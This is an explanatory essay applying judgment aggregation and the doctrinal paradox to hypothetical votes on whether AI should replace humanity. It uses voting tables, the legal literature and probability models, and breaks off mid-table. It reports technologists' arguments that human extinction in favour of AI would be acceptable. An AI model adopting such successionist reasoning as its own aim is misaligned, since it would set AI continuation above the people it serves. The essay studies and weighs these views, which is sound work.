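# Premise-based and conclusion-based majority voting on whether AI should succeed humanity

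## How can majorities back every premise for AI succession and still reject it?

AI succession means that artificial intelligence replaces humanity and humans go extinct. Some technologists argue that this should happen. Whether they are right depends mainly on whether AI systems would be conscious, whether their lives would go well, and how bad the end of humanity would be. A group that wants to settle the matter by majority vote can vote on succession itself, or vote on each of these questions and derive the answer from the results. The two methods can give opposite answers, even if every member reasons correctly.

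Legal scholars described this problem in the early 1990s, in work on courts with several judges. Philosophers and economists have since built on that work to develop the field of judgment aggregation, which studies how groups can combine their members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions. No published work seems to apply that field to AI succession, so the succession examples below are hypothetical.

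### Who wants succession, and who does not

The idea that AI should succeed humanity has had a following in the technology industry for about a decade. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that in 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing that humans should let digital minds take over. The effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement began in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wants advanced AI as fast as possible and has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

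At the symposium, Faggella argued roughly that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it now, as a torch carries a flame, but may not be the best carrier. If AI could take consciousness much further and experience bliss that humans cannot imagine, he argued, humans should let it. A researcher from a large AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be acceptable if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

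Musk's own position has become harder to determine. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. The philosopher Émile Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took the post as an endorsement of replacing humanity, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying. But the post did not mention extinction, and International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) described it as a new version of an old warning from someone who still worries about AI safety.

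The opponents have different objections. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that AI could remain "just a tool for us". Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, argues that value is always value to someone, not value from some cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to themselves. But Samuel thinks a defence of humanity as it now exists is too weak, because the species has always changed, and calls for a new humanism for deciding which changes to welcome. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, explains why successionist ideas appeal to people who build AI, without assessing the ideas' merits. It argues that builders who fear what they are making feel a strong tension, which is relieved by a story in which they are heroes and the future is good. That may well be true of some builders, though a comforting belief can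 still be correct.

Other humanist writers discuss a milder proposal, handing control to a benevolent AI, which is not yet succession because humans might survive it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a lab employee who expects such a system to rule permanently and prefers that to his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo complains that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, responds to Musk's post and to the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that people should simply ask a superintelligence of godlike benevolence to arrange the universe as it sees fit.

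Not every plan for a posthuman future is a plan for succession. Torres (2026) writes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism because they want posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, through enhancement or mind uploading. Some of them hold that posthumans and ordinary humans could live side by side. Torres finds this implausible because posthumans would have no reason to keep a species that used up resources and served no purpose. If that forecast is right, voting for coexistence would in the long run mean voting for human extinction. But whether humans should coexist with posthumans is still a different question from whether AI should replace humanity, and the votes discussed below concern only the second.

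### Two ways to count the same opinions

A listener could accept some parts of Faggella's argument and reject others. Three premises bring this out:

- **C**: AI would be conscious.
- **G**: If conscious, it would flourish.
- **N**: Human extinction is not bad enough to rule succession out.

The conclusion is that AI should succeed humanity. A connection rule states which combinations of answers on the premises make the conclusion true. The simplest is the conjunctive rule, under which succession is right if and only if C, G and N are all true. Other rules are possible, but we assume for now that everyone in the group accepts this one.

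Under the premise-based procedure, the group takes a majority vote on each premise, and the connection rule then determines the conclusion. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each voter works out privately whether succession is right, and the group takes a single majority vote on that question.

In a group of three voters, Voter 1 expects AI to be conscious and to flourish, but thinks human extinction is bad enough to rule out succession. Voter 2 does not believe that a machine could be conscious, but accepts that a conscious one would live well and does not think extinction is bad enough to rule out succession. (G is a conditional, so a person can accept it while denying C.) Voter 3 expects AI to be conscious and agrees with Voter 2 about extinction, but thinks the AI's existence would be miserable.

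| | C: conscious | G: would flourish | N: extinction no bar | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 3–0 |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, so under the conjunctive rule the premise-based procedure yields succession. The conclusion-based procedure yields a unanimous rejection. This is a divergence, meaning a case in which the two procedures give opposite answers from the same individual judgments.

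No voter in the table has made a logical error. Each rejects exactly one premise, and under the conjunctive rule that is enough to reject succession. But each voter rejects a different premise, so when the group votes on the premises separately, each one passes two to one. When the group votes directly on succession, all three voters reject it.

List and Pettit (2002) describe the same pattern in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, using an example that Pettit had used before. Employees who own their company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different one of these points, so majorities affirm all three while everyone opposes the sacrifice. With C, G and N in place of the danger, the guard and the pay, the table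 is the same apart from the order of its rows and columns.

The premise votes and the direct vote can diverge even if some voters want succession. Suppose two of five voters accept all three premises and want succession, while the other three each reject a different premise and so oppose succession. Every premise then passes by four votes to one, but succession still loses the direct vote by three to two.

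A judgment in List and Pettit's sense is either yes or no, with no degrees of confidence. Real opinions about machine consciousness are seldom so definite. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of each of the three premises, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 34 per cent sure that all of them are true (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343). Such a person might say yes to every premise and no to succession. That mismatch would have a different cause from the majority's, and it does not occur in the table, where each voter rejects succession because they reject one of the premises.

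### Why the disagreement runs one way

With two procedures and two possible answers there are four combinations. Under the conjunctive rule one of them cannot occur.

Let *s* be the number of voters who accept succession, and let *c*, *g* and *n* be the numbers who accept C, G and N. Assume an odd number of voters, so that there are no ties. A voter who accepts succession must accept all three premises, so *s* cannot be larger than *c*, *g* or *n*. If *s* is a majority, then *c*, *g* and *n* are majorities too, and the premise vote favours succession just as the direct vote does.

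The converse is false, as the table shows. *c*, *g* and *n* can all be majorities while *s* is a minority or even zero, because the three majorities may consist of different people. So whenever the two votes diverge under the conjunctive rule, the premise vote approves succession and the direct vote rejects it.

The premise-based procedure therefore favors supporters of succession. If the members' opinions stay fixed, switching from a direct vote to a premise vote can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse.

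Opponents of succession could not escape the result by asking instead whether humanity should continue. Under the same rule, refusing succession is right if at least one of the premises is false. The group would vote on whether AI would lack consciousness, whether a conscious AI would fail to flourish, and whether extinction is bad enough to rule succession out. In the three-voter case, each of these fails by one vote to two, so the premise vote again leads to succession. List and Pettit point out that an "or" among premises is an "and" among their denials, so the paradox can arise with either. A different connection rule, such as one on which any single premise sufficed for succession, would reverse the direction of the paradox.

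There are limits on how far the two votes can diverge. Everyone who rejects succession casts at least one "no" on a premise, so the number of people who reject it cannot exceed the total number of "no" votes on C, G and N. Unanimous rejection therefore requires average support for the premises of two thirds or less, and in the three-voter table it is exactly two thirds. If more than five sixths of the voters support each premise, the "no" votes total less than half the number of voters, so a majority must accept succession and the two votes agree. Even when support is low enough for the votes to diverge, whether they do depends on how actual opinions are spread across the premises, which is an empirical question.

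### From breach of contract to a general problem

The work that led to this result began with *Unpacking the Court* (1986), in which the American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager asked whether judges who each have a consistent and coherent view of the law will, as a panel, produce consistent and coherent decisions. They answered yes for consistency, by which they meant the absence of contradiction. They found no such simple relationship for coherence, because a panel's coherence also depends on how well the judges' understandings of coherence fit together.

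Later writers often trace the paradox to that article, but Mongin (2012) points out in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* that it first appeared in an article Kornhauser published alone in 1992, and became central only in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). In the 1993 paper's example, now the standard illustration, a court of three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it.

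| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 2–1 |

The defendant owes nothing if the court counts votes on the outcome, but must pay if it counts votes on the two issues and then applies the law. Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox, after the legal doctrine that ties the issues to the outcome. Mongin notes that they devised this toy example, which is simpler than actual contract law, because the genuine cases were too intricate to look paradoxical. Unlike the succession table, the example has only two premises. With two premises, the two majorities must share at least one member, here Judge 3, so somebody always accepts the conclusion. A group needs at least three premises for majorities to affirm all of them while everyone rejects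 the conclusion.

Kornhauser and Sager objected to letting a case depend on a voting protocol that nobody had deliberately chosen, though they did not think either way of counting was always better. They proposed a "metavote", in which the judges would first discuss and then vote on which method to use, considering factors such as the independence of the issues and the seriousness of the consequences. A group voting on succession would follow the same advice by choosing its procedure before it knew which answer each would give. However, members who could guess the answers might vote for whichever procedure favored their side.

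In 2001, Philip Pettit argued that the problem extends beyond courts to any group that has to reason its way to decisions as a body, such as a review panel, a political party or a church. Pettit called it the discursive dilemma. When majority votes on the reasons conflict with the majority vote on the outcome, Pettit holds that the votes on the reasons should prevail, because a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has democratically committed itself to principles that require the decision.

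Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, agreed that the paradox can occur in any group of three or more, but objected to such a general preference for reasons. In their counterexample, three friends are choosing where to have dinner. Patricia and Jane want the bistro, and Lisa wants ribs. Patricia and Lisa care about the quality of the food, while Jane cares only about convenience, and the bistro is around the corner. If they voted on what should count, they would choose quality, and if they then voted on quality, they would choose the ribs, since Jane agrees with Lisa that the ribs are better. Yet it would be bizarre to send them to the rib restaurant when two of them want the bistro. Preferences belong to the people who have them, and a group that adds up preferences can ignore the reasons behind them. Judgments are different because they can be wrong by a standard independent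 of the person who makes them.

On this distinction, C and G are plainly judgments, because whether an AI would be conscious, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone wishes. N is less clear. A voter may reject it because of a moral belief about the badness of extinction, which others could show to be mistaken, or out of attachment to humanity, like the attachment people have to their families. Samuel's remark that humans are valuable to themselves can be read either way. The more N resembles the choice of a restaurant, the odder it would be for the other two voters to overrule Voter 1 on it and then present the result as the group's reasoned conclusion.

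In 2002, two years before Kornhauser and Sager published these objections, List and Pettit had restated the problem in a general, logical form that also changed it. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods of reaching a decision. List and Pettit instead imagined a group that votes on the premises, the conclusion and the rule that connects them. In the succession example, majorities would affirm C, G and N. All three voters would affirm that succession is right if and only if C, G and N are true, and all three would deny that succession is right. These five judgments are inconsistent, yet majority voting attributes them all to the group. This contradiction is the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk inconsistency, or it can insist on consistency and overrule the majority on at least one question. List and Pettit also proved that the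 difficulty extends beyond majority voting to a wide class of voting rules.

They also pointed out that the premise-based procedure is only one way to restore coherence. The group could instead keep its verdict on the conclusion and give up a premise. The three voters would then reason that because succession is wrong, C, G or N must be false. But their votes give no basis for choosing which premise to reject, since each has the same two-to-one support.

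Most of the later literature treats "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" as two names for one problem. Mongin distinguishes them by their form, since the paradox also occurs outside courts. The doctrinal paradox requires a distinction between premises and conclusion, because one of its two voting methods starts from the premises and the other from the conclusion. The discursive dilemma requires only a set of propositions that contradict one another. Mongin thinks this second formulation made a powerful theory possible but left out the structure of issues and case from which lawyers reason, which mattered in the original cases. It also treats the legal doctrine as one more proposition that can be expressed in elementary logic and voted on like the rest, when a doctrine may be more like a rule or command that binds the judges before they vote.

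A divergence, as defined above, is a doctrinal paradox in Mongin's sense. The distinction hardly matters for the three voters, because they all accept the conjunctive rule, but it would matter if some of them rejected it. Judges find their connection rule in statutes and precedents, but no such authority exists for succession. Someone might accept C, G and N and still hold that AI may replace humanity only if humans consent. That person could vote yes on every premise and no on succession without contradiction, because they reject the conjunctive rule.

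## Which questions must be settled before succession can be judged?

Before a group can vote on C, G and N, its members need to agree on what each one means. This is difficult because the three premises are different kinds of claim. Whether AI would be conscious is a question of fact. Whether it would flourish is partly a forecast and partly a question about what makes a life go well. Whether human extinction rules out succession is a moral question, and many people's answers would depend on how humans died out.

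### Consciousness

C is the claim that AI would have subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness and distinguish from processing information or behaving intelligently. It is a prediction about machines that nobody has built, not a claim about value, so two voters who disagree about C may be imagining different machines.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander thinks an acceptable successor would have to be conscious, because if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever, that would be a loss and perhaps a total one. Alexander is uncertain whether AI would meet this condition. Consciousness may be a basic feature of information processing, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete humans would be at least as conscious as they are, or it may come from only a few kinds of processing, in which case a very powerful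 AI could have none. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI systems have nothing resembling them.

Not everyone requires a successor to be conscious. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) consider what people should do if climate change or an incurable virus were slowly driving humanity to extinction. They propose creating humanoid robots to carry on what was best in the species, and they ask that these heirs be at least "sentient (conscious) or rational", so an heir that could reason but not feel would qualify. They suggest that even an unconscious heir could keep human knowledge and skills available to any extraterrestrials who arrived later.

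*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a published reply, accepts that some goods, such as satisfied desires, virtue, knowledge and valuable relationships, may not depend on experience. But it questions whether they would be worth much if nobody experienced anything at all. Few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they became brilliant pianists or chess players in that time. The reply raises the same doubt about a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, make unprecedented advances in every field with no conscious observers. This argument relies on an intuition that people who value achievement for its own sake may not share.

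Someone who sides with Lavazza and Vilaça can vote no on C, the consciousness premise, and still favour succession. They may be right about C, but they reject the conjunctive rule, which makes consciousness a requirement for favouring succession.

### Flourishing

A conscious successor might be miserable, and then its consciousness would count against succession. G excludes this possibility. It is a conditional, and voters need to read it in the ordinary way, as a claim about how things would go for AI if it were conscious. In elementary logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is automatically true, so anyone who denied C would have to accept G. On the ordinary reading, a person can doubt that AI would be conscious but still expect that a conscious AI would suffer, and so reject G.

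To answer G, a voter needs a forecast and a theory of well-being. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter in the end, will ask whether the AI would enjoy itself. Others will ask whether it would have friends, understand the world, or get what it wants. A majority for G may therefore include voters who expect quite different futures.

Alexander thinks AI successors should not only be conscious but also be distinct individuals who care about things like art, science and philosophy. By contrast, a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, would study physics because it helps make paperclips, but would have no use for art. Alexander suspects that music is a by-product of how human brains work, and that ruthless optimisation for a single goal might remove it. A voter who thinks a life without art or curiosity cannot go well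 can consider all this under G. A voter who values art whether or not it makes the AI better off would need a fourth premise.

### Extinction

Torres classifies views about human extinction by distinguishing going extinct from being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or killed people against their will, but people disagree about whether being extinct also matters.

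According to what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. On these views, an AI that killed eight billion people would cause the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could have so many victims, but if everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity could disappear without anything bad happening. Torres holds a qualified version of this view.

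Further-loss views also count what would be missing afterwards as bad. Derek Parfit, who made the idea famous, argued that the difference between 99 per cent of humanity dying and everyone dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent dying. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and lifetimes of a century. Others care more about unfinished projects, such as a complete science of the universe, or about the end of human singing, jokes and friendship. On these views, even voluntary extinction can be terrible. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

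Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most of them also think that killing people to bring extinction about would be wrong. David Benatar, for instance, thinks that humanity should die out only by ceasing to have children.

Each of these views identifies what would make extinction bad, but none alone settles N, the question of whether extinction would be bad enough to rule out succession. Still, the likely answers are fairly clear once the voter knows how humanity would end.

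| View | N if AI killed everyone | N if people freely stopped having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | no | yes |
| Further-loss | no, unless the AI's future outweighs the deaths and the loss | no, unless the AI's future makes up for the loss |
| Pro-extinctionist | usually no | yes |

People who give the further-loss answers see the most badness in extinction, but they could turn out to be the readiest to excuse it, depending on what they think is lost. If the loss is the happiness future people would have had, a flourishing AI could supply happiness of the same sort. Some estimates of that loss already include at least 10^58 digital people living in vast computer simulations. For someone who counts only total happiness, a large enough population of happy AIs would outweigh the death of everybody now alive. Someone who mourns human songs and jokes would find much less comfort in those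 AIs.

Some further-loss theorists also use the word "human" broadly. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On such definitions, a suitable AI could wipe out *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. A voter who uses such a definition could accept N without considering the end of the species, so the ballot would need to say that "human" means *Homo sapiens*. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* distinguishes "malignant" extinction from a "benign" kind, in which the species disappears but its individual members survive as posthumans. Even with "human" defined, N would be ambiguous, because a voter might accept it for one kind of extinction and reject it for the other.

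A pro-extinctionist can accept N without supporting succession. Arthur Schopenhauer believed that life alternates endlessly between need and boredom, and a later German pessimist, Eduard von Hartmann, hoped that science would find a way to end all life in the universe. People with such views would see a conscious AI as one more sufferer, so they would presumably accept N and reject G. An environmentalist who wants humans gone for the sake of other species might accept N and take little interest in C or G.

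Lavazza and Vilaça could well vote the other way. They regard extinction as a loss of value that people should try to prevent, and they propose their robots as a fallback if prevention fails. Someone could consistently support that plan and still reject N whenever humanity could otherwise survive.

Alexander also worries about force. Suppose that a fleet of advanced aliens is on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, yet Alexander expects that even Larry Page would side with the humans. Alexander puts the rights to life, liberty and property first, and would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace humans by force. One voter could treat this as a reason to reject N, since a violent extinction is worse than a peaceful one. Another voter with the same objection could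 say that succession also requires consent, without voting against any premise.

### Changing the wording of N

Suppose the group replaces N with the stricter premise that human extinction is not bad at all. Under the conjunctive rule, the two procedures can give different results only if every premise wins a majority. So if most voters think extinction is bad, the group rejects succession under both procedures.

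In the three-voter example of unanimous rejection, suppose Voters 2 and 3 accepted N because they think extinction is bad, but not bad enough to rule succession out. If the premise were instead that extinction is not bad at all, all three voters would reject it. The premise-based procedure would then reject succession, as the voters themselves do, without anyone having changed their mind about AI or extinction.

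Under the strict wording, the conjunctive rule forbids succession if extinction is bad at all, no matter what is gained. People often accept bad things for the sake of better ones, and Voters 2 and 3 evidently think they might do so here. A group that uses the strict wording to avoid divergence could end up with a rule that hardly any of its members believe.

The original wording has a different weakness. To judge whether extinction is bad enough to rule succession out, voters need some idea of what succession would offer in return, which depends on C and G. Some voters will also start out certain that succession would be wrong and infer that extinction must be bad enough to rule it out, so they will in effect be voting on succession when they vote on N.

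Cariani raises a more general form of this objection in *Aggregating with Reason(s)* (2013). Premise voting assumes that the group has agreed beforehand which propositions are the reasons and which is the conclusion, but people differ about this even when they agree on every proposition. One person may believe a first claim because of a second, and another may believe the second because of the first, yet both would cast the same yes and no votes.

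### Splitting a premise

A group also has to decide how many questions to ask. Suppose all three voters accept N. Voter 1 also accepts both C and G, Voter 2 accepts C but not G, and Voter 3 accepts G but not C. The group could vote on C and G separately or hold one vote on whether AI would be conscious and flourish.

| | C | G | "Conscious and flourishing" | N | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
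| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 2–1 | yes, 3–0 | no, 2–1 |

If the group votes on C, G and N separately, all three pass and the premise-based procedure leads to succession. With the combined vote, the premise about AI fails, so the same procedure leads to refusal. The direct vote on succession is two to one against in either case. If the group combined all three premises into a single question, the premise vote would be the same as the direct vote.

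In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz show that the result of premise-based voting can depend on which propositions are treated as premises. In their example, a group has to judge the claim "(P or Q) and (R or S)". Majorities reject each of P, Q, R and S, but majorities accept "P or Q" and "R or S". The group therefore rejects the claim if it votes on the four simple propositions and accepts it if it votes on the two "or" statements. Bovens and Rabinowicz call the premise-based procedure unstable for this reason and note that the conclusion-based procedure does not have this defect. They leave open how serious the defect is.

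Their example goes in the opposite direction from the succession table because it divides the question at an "or" instead of an "and". One could divide C the same way. Perhaps Voter 1 believes any sufficiently intelligent machine is conscious, but doubts that engineers will try to build consciousness in deliberately. Voter 2 thinks intelligence alone would not produce consciousness, but that engineers will deliberately build it in. Voter 3 rejects both ideas. A direct vote on C passes two to one. But if the group votes separately on the two routes to consciousness, each fails two to one, and C fails with them.

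Under the conjunctive rule, splitting a premise at an "and" can turn the group's refusal into acceptance but never the reverse, just like switching from a direct vote to a premise vote. Splitting a premise at an "or" can only turn acceptance into refusal, because anyone who accepts one of the alternatives also accepts the "or" statement.

Succession has no single natural set of questions like the one legal doctrine gives judges. One reason to ask about C and G separately is that they call for different kinds of knowledge. Someone who has studied theories of consciousness for years may have no special insight into what would make a machine's life good. But the same reasoning would justify splitting G into a forecast about AI and a theory of well-being, and there is no obvious place to stop. Whoever drafts the questions can therefore affect the answer, even unintentionally.

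### A rule that lets flourishing make up for extinction

Under the conjunctive rule, anyone who rejects N must reject succession, however good the AI's future would be. Some supporters of succession concede that the end of humanity would be bad but argue that a conscious, flourishing successor would make up for it. Their reasoning fits a compensatory rule, under which succession is right if and only if either human extinction is not bad or C and G both hold.

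The first half of this rule is open to objection, because an equivalence theorist who sees nothing bad in a voluntary extinction could accept succession without having any reason to want it, particularly if the AI would feel nothing. Only a pro-extinctionist would count the extinction as a reason for succession. The rule is more plausible if "right" means acceptable.

When every voter accepts the compensatory rule, the premise-based procedure can still favour succession while the direct vote goes against it.

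| | C | G | Extinction not bad | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 3–0 | no, 2–1 |

C and G both pass, which is enough for succession under the compensatory rule, although only Voter 1 wants it. In a second example, Voter 1 still wants succession, believing that AI would be conscious and would flourish. Voter 2 doubts that AI would be conscious but expects people to choose to stop having children, and doesn't think that would be bad. Voter 3 doubts that AI would be conscious and thinks extinction would be bad.

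| | C | G | Extinction not bad | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | no, 2–1 | yes, 3–0 | no, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 |

Here the direct vote favours succession, but the premise-based vote goes against it because most voters think extinction is bad and C did not win a majority. Voters 1 and 2 support succession for unrelated reasons, neither of which has majority support.

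List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives a purer case of the same problem. Three legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, another for religious reasons and the third for economic reasons. Any one of these reasons would be sufficient, but each loses by two votes to one, so a premise-based vote would leave the habitat unprotected.

*Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* proves that only a conjunctive rule guarantees that any proposal that passes a direct vote will also pass a premise-based one. Only a disjunctive rule like the legislators', on which any one premise suffices, guarantees that any proposal that fails a direct vote will also fail a premise-based one. The compensatory rule mixes an "and" with an "or", so it guarantees neither. People who believe that flourishing can compensate for extinction therefore cannot count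 on the advantage that premise voting gives supporters of succession under the conjunctive rule.

The compensatory rule is safer in one respect. Under the conjunctive rule, premise votes can lead to succession even when every voter opposes it. This cannot happen when everyone accepts the compensatory rule and the number of voters is odd. If a majority thinks extinction is not bad, everyone in that majority favours succession. If C and G each win a majority, the two majorities overlap, as in the contract case, and anyone in both favours succession. Premise votes also cannot reject succession when every voter supports it. Each supporter must either think extinction is not bad or accept both C and G, so with an odd number of voters, at least one of these views must have a majority.

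### When voters do not share a rule

So far every voter has accepted the same connection rule, which is an optimistic assumption for succession. Voter 1 in the original example, who accepts C and G but not N, could not sincerely adopt the compensatory rule. If all three voters think extinction is bad, Voters 2 and 3 may accept N because they think a flourishing successor would make up for the loss. In that case, their disagreement with Voter 1 about N is really about the rule, and the group could vote on the rule directly.

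| | The compensatory rule is correct | C | G | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes to C and G, but no to the rule | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Voter 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 3–0 |

C, G and the compensatory rule each win a majority, and together they imply succession, which all three voters reject. The votes are the same as in the original example, with the rule in place of N. So unanimous groups lose their protection once voters dispute the rule itself.

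This group has a majority for one rule, but another might agree on every premise and have no majority for any rule. Imagine three people who all believe that AI would be conscious, that it would flourish, that human extinction would be bad, and that humans would never consent to it. The first thinks the AI's flourishing makes up for extinction, and so favours succession. The second thinks nothing could make up for it. The third thinks flourishing could make up for it, but only if humans consented. The votes on the premises would be unanimous but would not decide whether AI should succeed humanity, because each rule has one supporter and two opponents. The direct vote would reject succession by two to one.

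Kornhauser and Sager describe a community that is considering drastic cuts in car emissions. Everyone agrees that the cuts are right if climate change would otherwise be severe, and they disagree only about whether it would be. A premise vote works well here because the answer to the factual question determines what to do. The three people in the last example instead agree on all the facts but disagree about what follows from them.

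Such a group could try to make the disputed condition another premise, for instance by voting on whether humans would consent. That would satisfy members who already think consent is necessary, but the others would be voting on a question they consider irrelevant, and the group would still need a rule for how much consent matters. Alternatively, the group could vote on the rule. List points out that members may disagree about logical relations as well as about premises and conclusions, and that the questions a group votes on can include several competing rules.

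If the rule does go on the ballot, its "if and only if" must be interpreted carefully. In elementary logic, such a statement is true whenever both sides are true or both are false. Suppose a voter doubts that AI would be conscious, opposes succession, and believes that succession would also require human consent. This voter thinks it false that succession is right and false that C, G and N all hold, so under elementary logic they would have to accept the conjunctive rule, even though they believe it omits an essential condition. Mongin makes this point about a judge who thinks that liability depends on a further issue besides the contract and the breach. The remedy is a logic of conditionals closer to ordinary speech, in which the judge can deny the rule without contradiction. Mongin sees no general reason to keep the rule off the ballot or to put it there. Judges do not normally vote on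 legal doctrine, but they may sometimes do so.

Miller found in 2008 that the discursive dilemma, the conflict between a group's reasons and its conclusions, persists even in a model that does not require everyone to reason in the same way. Only a type of unanimity rule can guarantee that the group's decision is consistent with its supporting reasons, and only for a limited class of reasoning methods.

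Conclusion-based voting can at least produce an answer without an agreed rule, because each voter only says whether AI should succeed humanity. But the voters on the winning side may agree on nothing except that answer. In the group that agreed on every premise, the two opponents of succession would disagree with each other as soon as humans consented to it.

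## Would real majorities on the premises and the conclusion diverge?

The divergences described so far occur in small invented groups. Whether a real electorate would diverge in this way depends on how many people accept C, G and N together, which ordinary polls do not measure. A pollster who puts each question to a different sample learns how many people accept each premise, but not whether the same people accept all three. From here on, we again assume that everyone accepts the conjunctive rule.

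### What separate polls leave open

If polls found 60 per cent support for each premise, the premise-based procedure would lead to succession, but a direct vote could either approve or reject it.

Everyone who favours succession must accept the least popular premise, so support for all three cannot exceed 60 per cent. It reaches 60 per cent if the same 60 voters in every 100 accept all the premises. At the other extreme, each premise has 40 opponents in every 100 voters, which makes 120 "no" votes altogether, enough to give every voter at least one. For instance, voters 1 to 40 could reject C, voters 41 to 80 could reject G, and voters 81 to 100 could reject N along with voters 1 to 20. Then nobody accepts all three. If *c*, *g* and *n* now stand for the shares of the electorate that accept each premise, the share *s* that accepts all three obeys

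max(0, *c* + *g* + *n* − 2) ≤ *s* ≤ min(*c*, *g*, *n*).

If 60 per cent of people accept each of the three premises, and accepting one makes a person neither more nor less likely to accept the others, then 21.6 per cent accept all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and succession loses the direct vote by more than three to one. Under the same independence assumption, each premise would need about 79.4 per cent support (the cube root of one half) for a majority to accept all three.

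Both procedures reject succession if any premise lacks a majority, and both accept it if support for the premises averages more than five sixths, so separate polls are enough in these cases. Otherwise, pollsters have to ask the same people more than one question to find out whether the procedures diverge.

Asking each respondent about only two of the premises may be enough to show that the two procedures diverge. Suppose that each premise has 60 per cent support and that 36 per cent of people accept both premises in any given pair. Of the 60 people in every 100 who accept C, 36 also accept G and 36 also accept N, so at least 12 must accept all three. If *s* is the number who accept all three, the number who accept at least one is 180 − 108 + *s*. This cannot exceed 100, so *s* is at most 28. The conclusion therefore has between 12 and 28 per cent support and loses the direct vote, although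 every premise has a majority. More generally, the two procedures must disagree if every premise has a majority but fewer than half the voters accept both premises in some pair.

### What happens when opinions vary at random

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, worked out how often a divergence would occur if chance determined each voter's opinions. The main model has two premises, so it fits a group that already agrees on N and has to vote only on C and G. Each voter accepts both, only C, only G, or neither. The two procedures diverge exactly when three conditions hold:

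- those who accept both and those who accept only C together make up more than half the group;
- those who accept both and those who accept only G together make up more than half the group;
- those who accept both make up less than half.

List assumes that the probability of holding each of the four views is the same for every voter, and that voters form their opinions independently. With three voters, the majorities on the premises and the conclusion diverge only if one voter accepts both premises, another accepts only C, and the third accepts only G. If the four views are equally likely, each of the six ways to assign these views to the three voters has probability 1/64, so the chance of divergence is 6/64, or about 9 per cent.

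As the group grows, the chance that the majorities diverge rises and levels off at 25 per cent. Each premise then has an even chance of winning a narrow majority, and both win a quarter of the time. The share of voters who accept both premises stays close to a quarter, so the direct vote on the conclusion almost always fails. With three premises, the same reasoning gives a one-in-eight chance.

Equal likelihood is a very special case, however. List's calculations for some other mixtures of opinion come out quite differently.

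| Both / only C / only G / neither | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9% | 25% | 25% |
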